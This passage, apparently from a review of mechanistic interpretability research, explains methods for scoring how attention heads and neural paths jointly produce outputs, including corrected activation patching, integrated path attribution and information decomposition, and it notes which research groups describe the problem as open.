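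Scores based on individual interventions therefore rank the heads in the wrong order. Patching the primary heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.14, and patching the backups reduced it by 0.74. The remedy is to keep some downstream components at their normal values, so that they can't compensate. If $Y$ is the model's preference for the right answer, $a$ the original prompt, $a'$ an altered one, $M$ the patched components and $W$ the ones held fixed, the effect is

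$$Y\big(a, M(a), W(a)\big) - Y\big(a, M(a'), W(a)\big).$$

With this correction the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Since an analyst rarely knows which components to hold fixed, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices of $M$ and $W$. Trying every set is impossible, so their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth patching. It starts with large sets, which can reveal joint effects, and gradually moves to smaller ones. They tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the heads that JuntaLearner ranked highest damaged the chosen task more, and other tasks less, than deleting the heads that attribution methods chose. JuntaLearner also did at least as well as exact patching of single heads, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of candidates.

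This partly fixes a weakness of arrow strength, which requires the analyst to know which connections to cut together. But holding a backup at its normal value while patching the head it backs up creates another state that the network may never enter. The result is also a ranking of heads, which doesn't show how they are connected or what they compute.

#### Whole paths

Liu and colleagues keep the connections by scoring complete paths from input to output. They move the input gradually from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real one, and let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 along the way. A path through activations $A^0, A^1, \dots, A^L$ contributes

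$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{\partial A^0}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Each fraction is the sensitivity of one unit to the unit before it. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output, whereas flows measured in bits don't add up this way for an XOR or an AND gate.

Their toy network computes $a+b-ab$, with a hidden unit for the product. When $a=-1$ and $b=2$, the output is 3. The direct path from $a$ gets a score of −1 and the path through the product gets +1, for a total of 0. A single score for $a$ would therefore suggest that $a$ doesn't matter, even though setting $a$ to 0 changes the output from 3 to 2.

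Similar cancellation occurs in trained networks. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, Liu and colleagues chose a unit in the first hidden layer that was active on pictures of 3s but hardly affected the score for "3". This was because the strong positive and strong negative paths among its 16,384 downstream paths nearly cancelled.

A network with 12 such layers has about $10^{28}$ paths, which is too many to list. Liu and colleagues search for the strongest ones by calculating an upper limit for each group of paths and discarding groups whose limit is too low. In their tests, the search ran on a laptop in time proportional to the number of paths requested, but that speed isn't guaranteed in the worst case. The paths' contributions also depend on the baseline, which the analyst chooses.

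#### Redundant and synergistic information

Information decomposition measures joint effects without intervening. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a version with two sources and one target. Synergy is the total information the two sources give about the target, minus the least they could give together under any distribution that keeps each source's own relation to the target. For an XOR gate the minimum is 0, so the whole bit is synergy. For an AND gate, 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.5 are synergistic.

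With two sources, information decomposition detects the XOR relationship that pairwise measures miss. The number of parts then rises steeply, to 166 for four sources and 7,579 for five. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* mentions subsampling as one way researchers have applied decomposition to large networks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues drew their pairs of attention heads as a network, in which the strongest synergistic links connected heads efficiently across the whole model and the redundant links formed separate clusters. An XOR among three heads would not show up in these links, because each link covers only two heads.

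*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) measured groups of three heads in the first layers of GPT-2, BERT and a third model. It scored each trio by its joint information minus the information shared by its pairs. Three copies of a fair bit would score 2 − 3 = −1, and the three bits of an XOR gate would score 1 − 0 = 1. Every trio had a negative score, which indicates redundancy, but because the score is a net figure, a trio with a negative score could still contain some synergy. Overlap is unsurprising in the first layer, where the heads all receive nearly the raw input, and the finding fits Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' picture of redundant early layers.

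### Who describes the problem as open

Melander and colleagues call it "a key open problem" to "characterize how networks causally integrate distributed latent features across channels and neurons". Their method addresses part of this problem by finding groups of channels that act together within one layer. They tested it on image classifiers and models of the retina. For language models, they have so far examined only how the method scales.

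Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Melander's, extended the work across layers later that year. They describe their search for the strongest paths as "an initial effort towards a full explanation". Both groups study how components jointly produce an output, using gradients instead of flows measured in bits.

Other researchers point to different difficulties. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* observes that "no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to test" and calls this an open challenge. Sutter and colleagues leave open how to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and note that researchers never settled the same question for probes. For the weaknesses of current circuit discovery, Makou and colleagues cite *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a long list of unsolved problems in the field.

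Kamath and colleagues identify a narrower gap. Positions compete for attention, so explaining why a head attended to one word may require explaining why it ignored the others. Their method calculates the negative influences involved, but people still have to find the important ones by hand.
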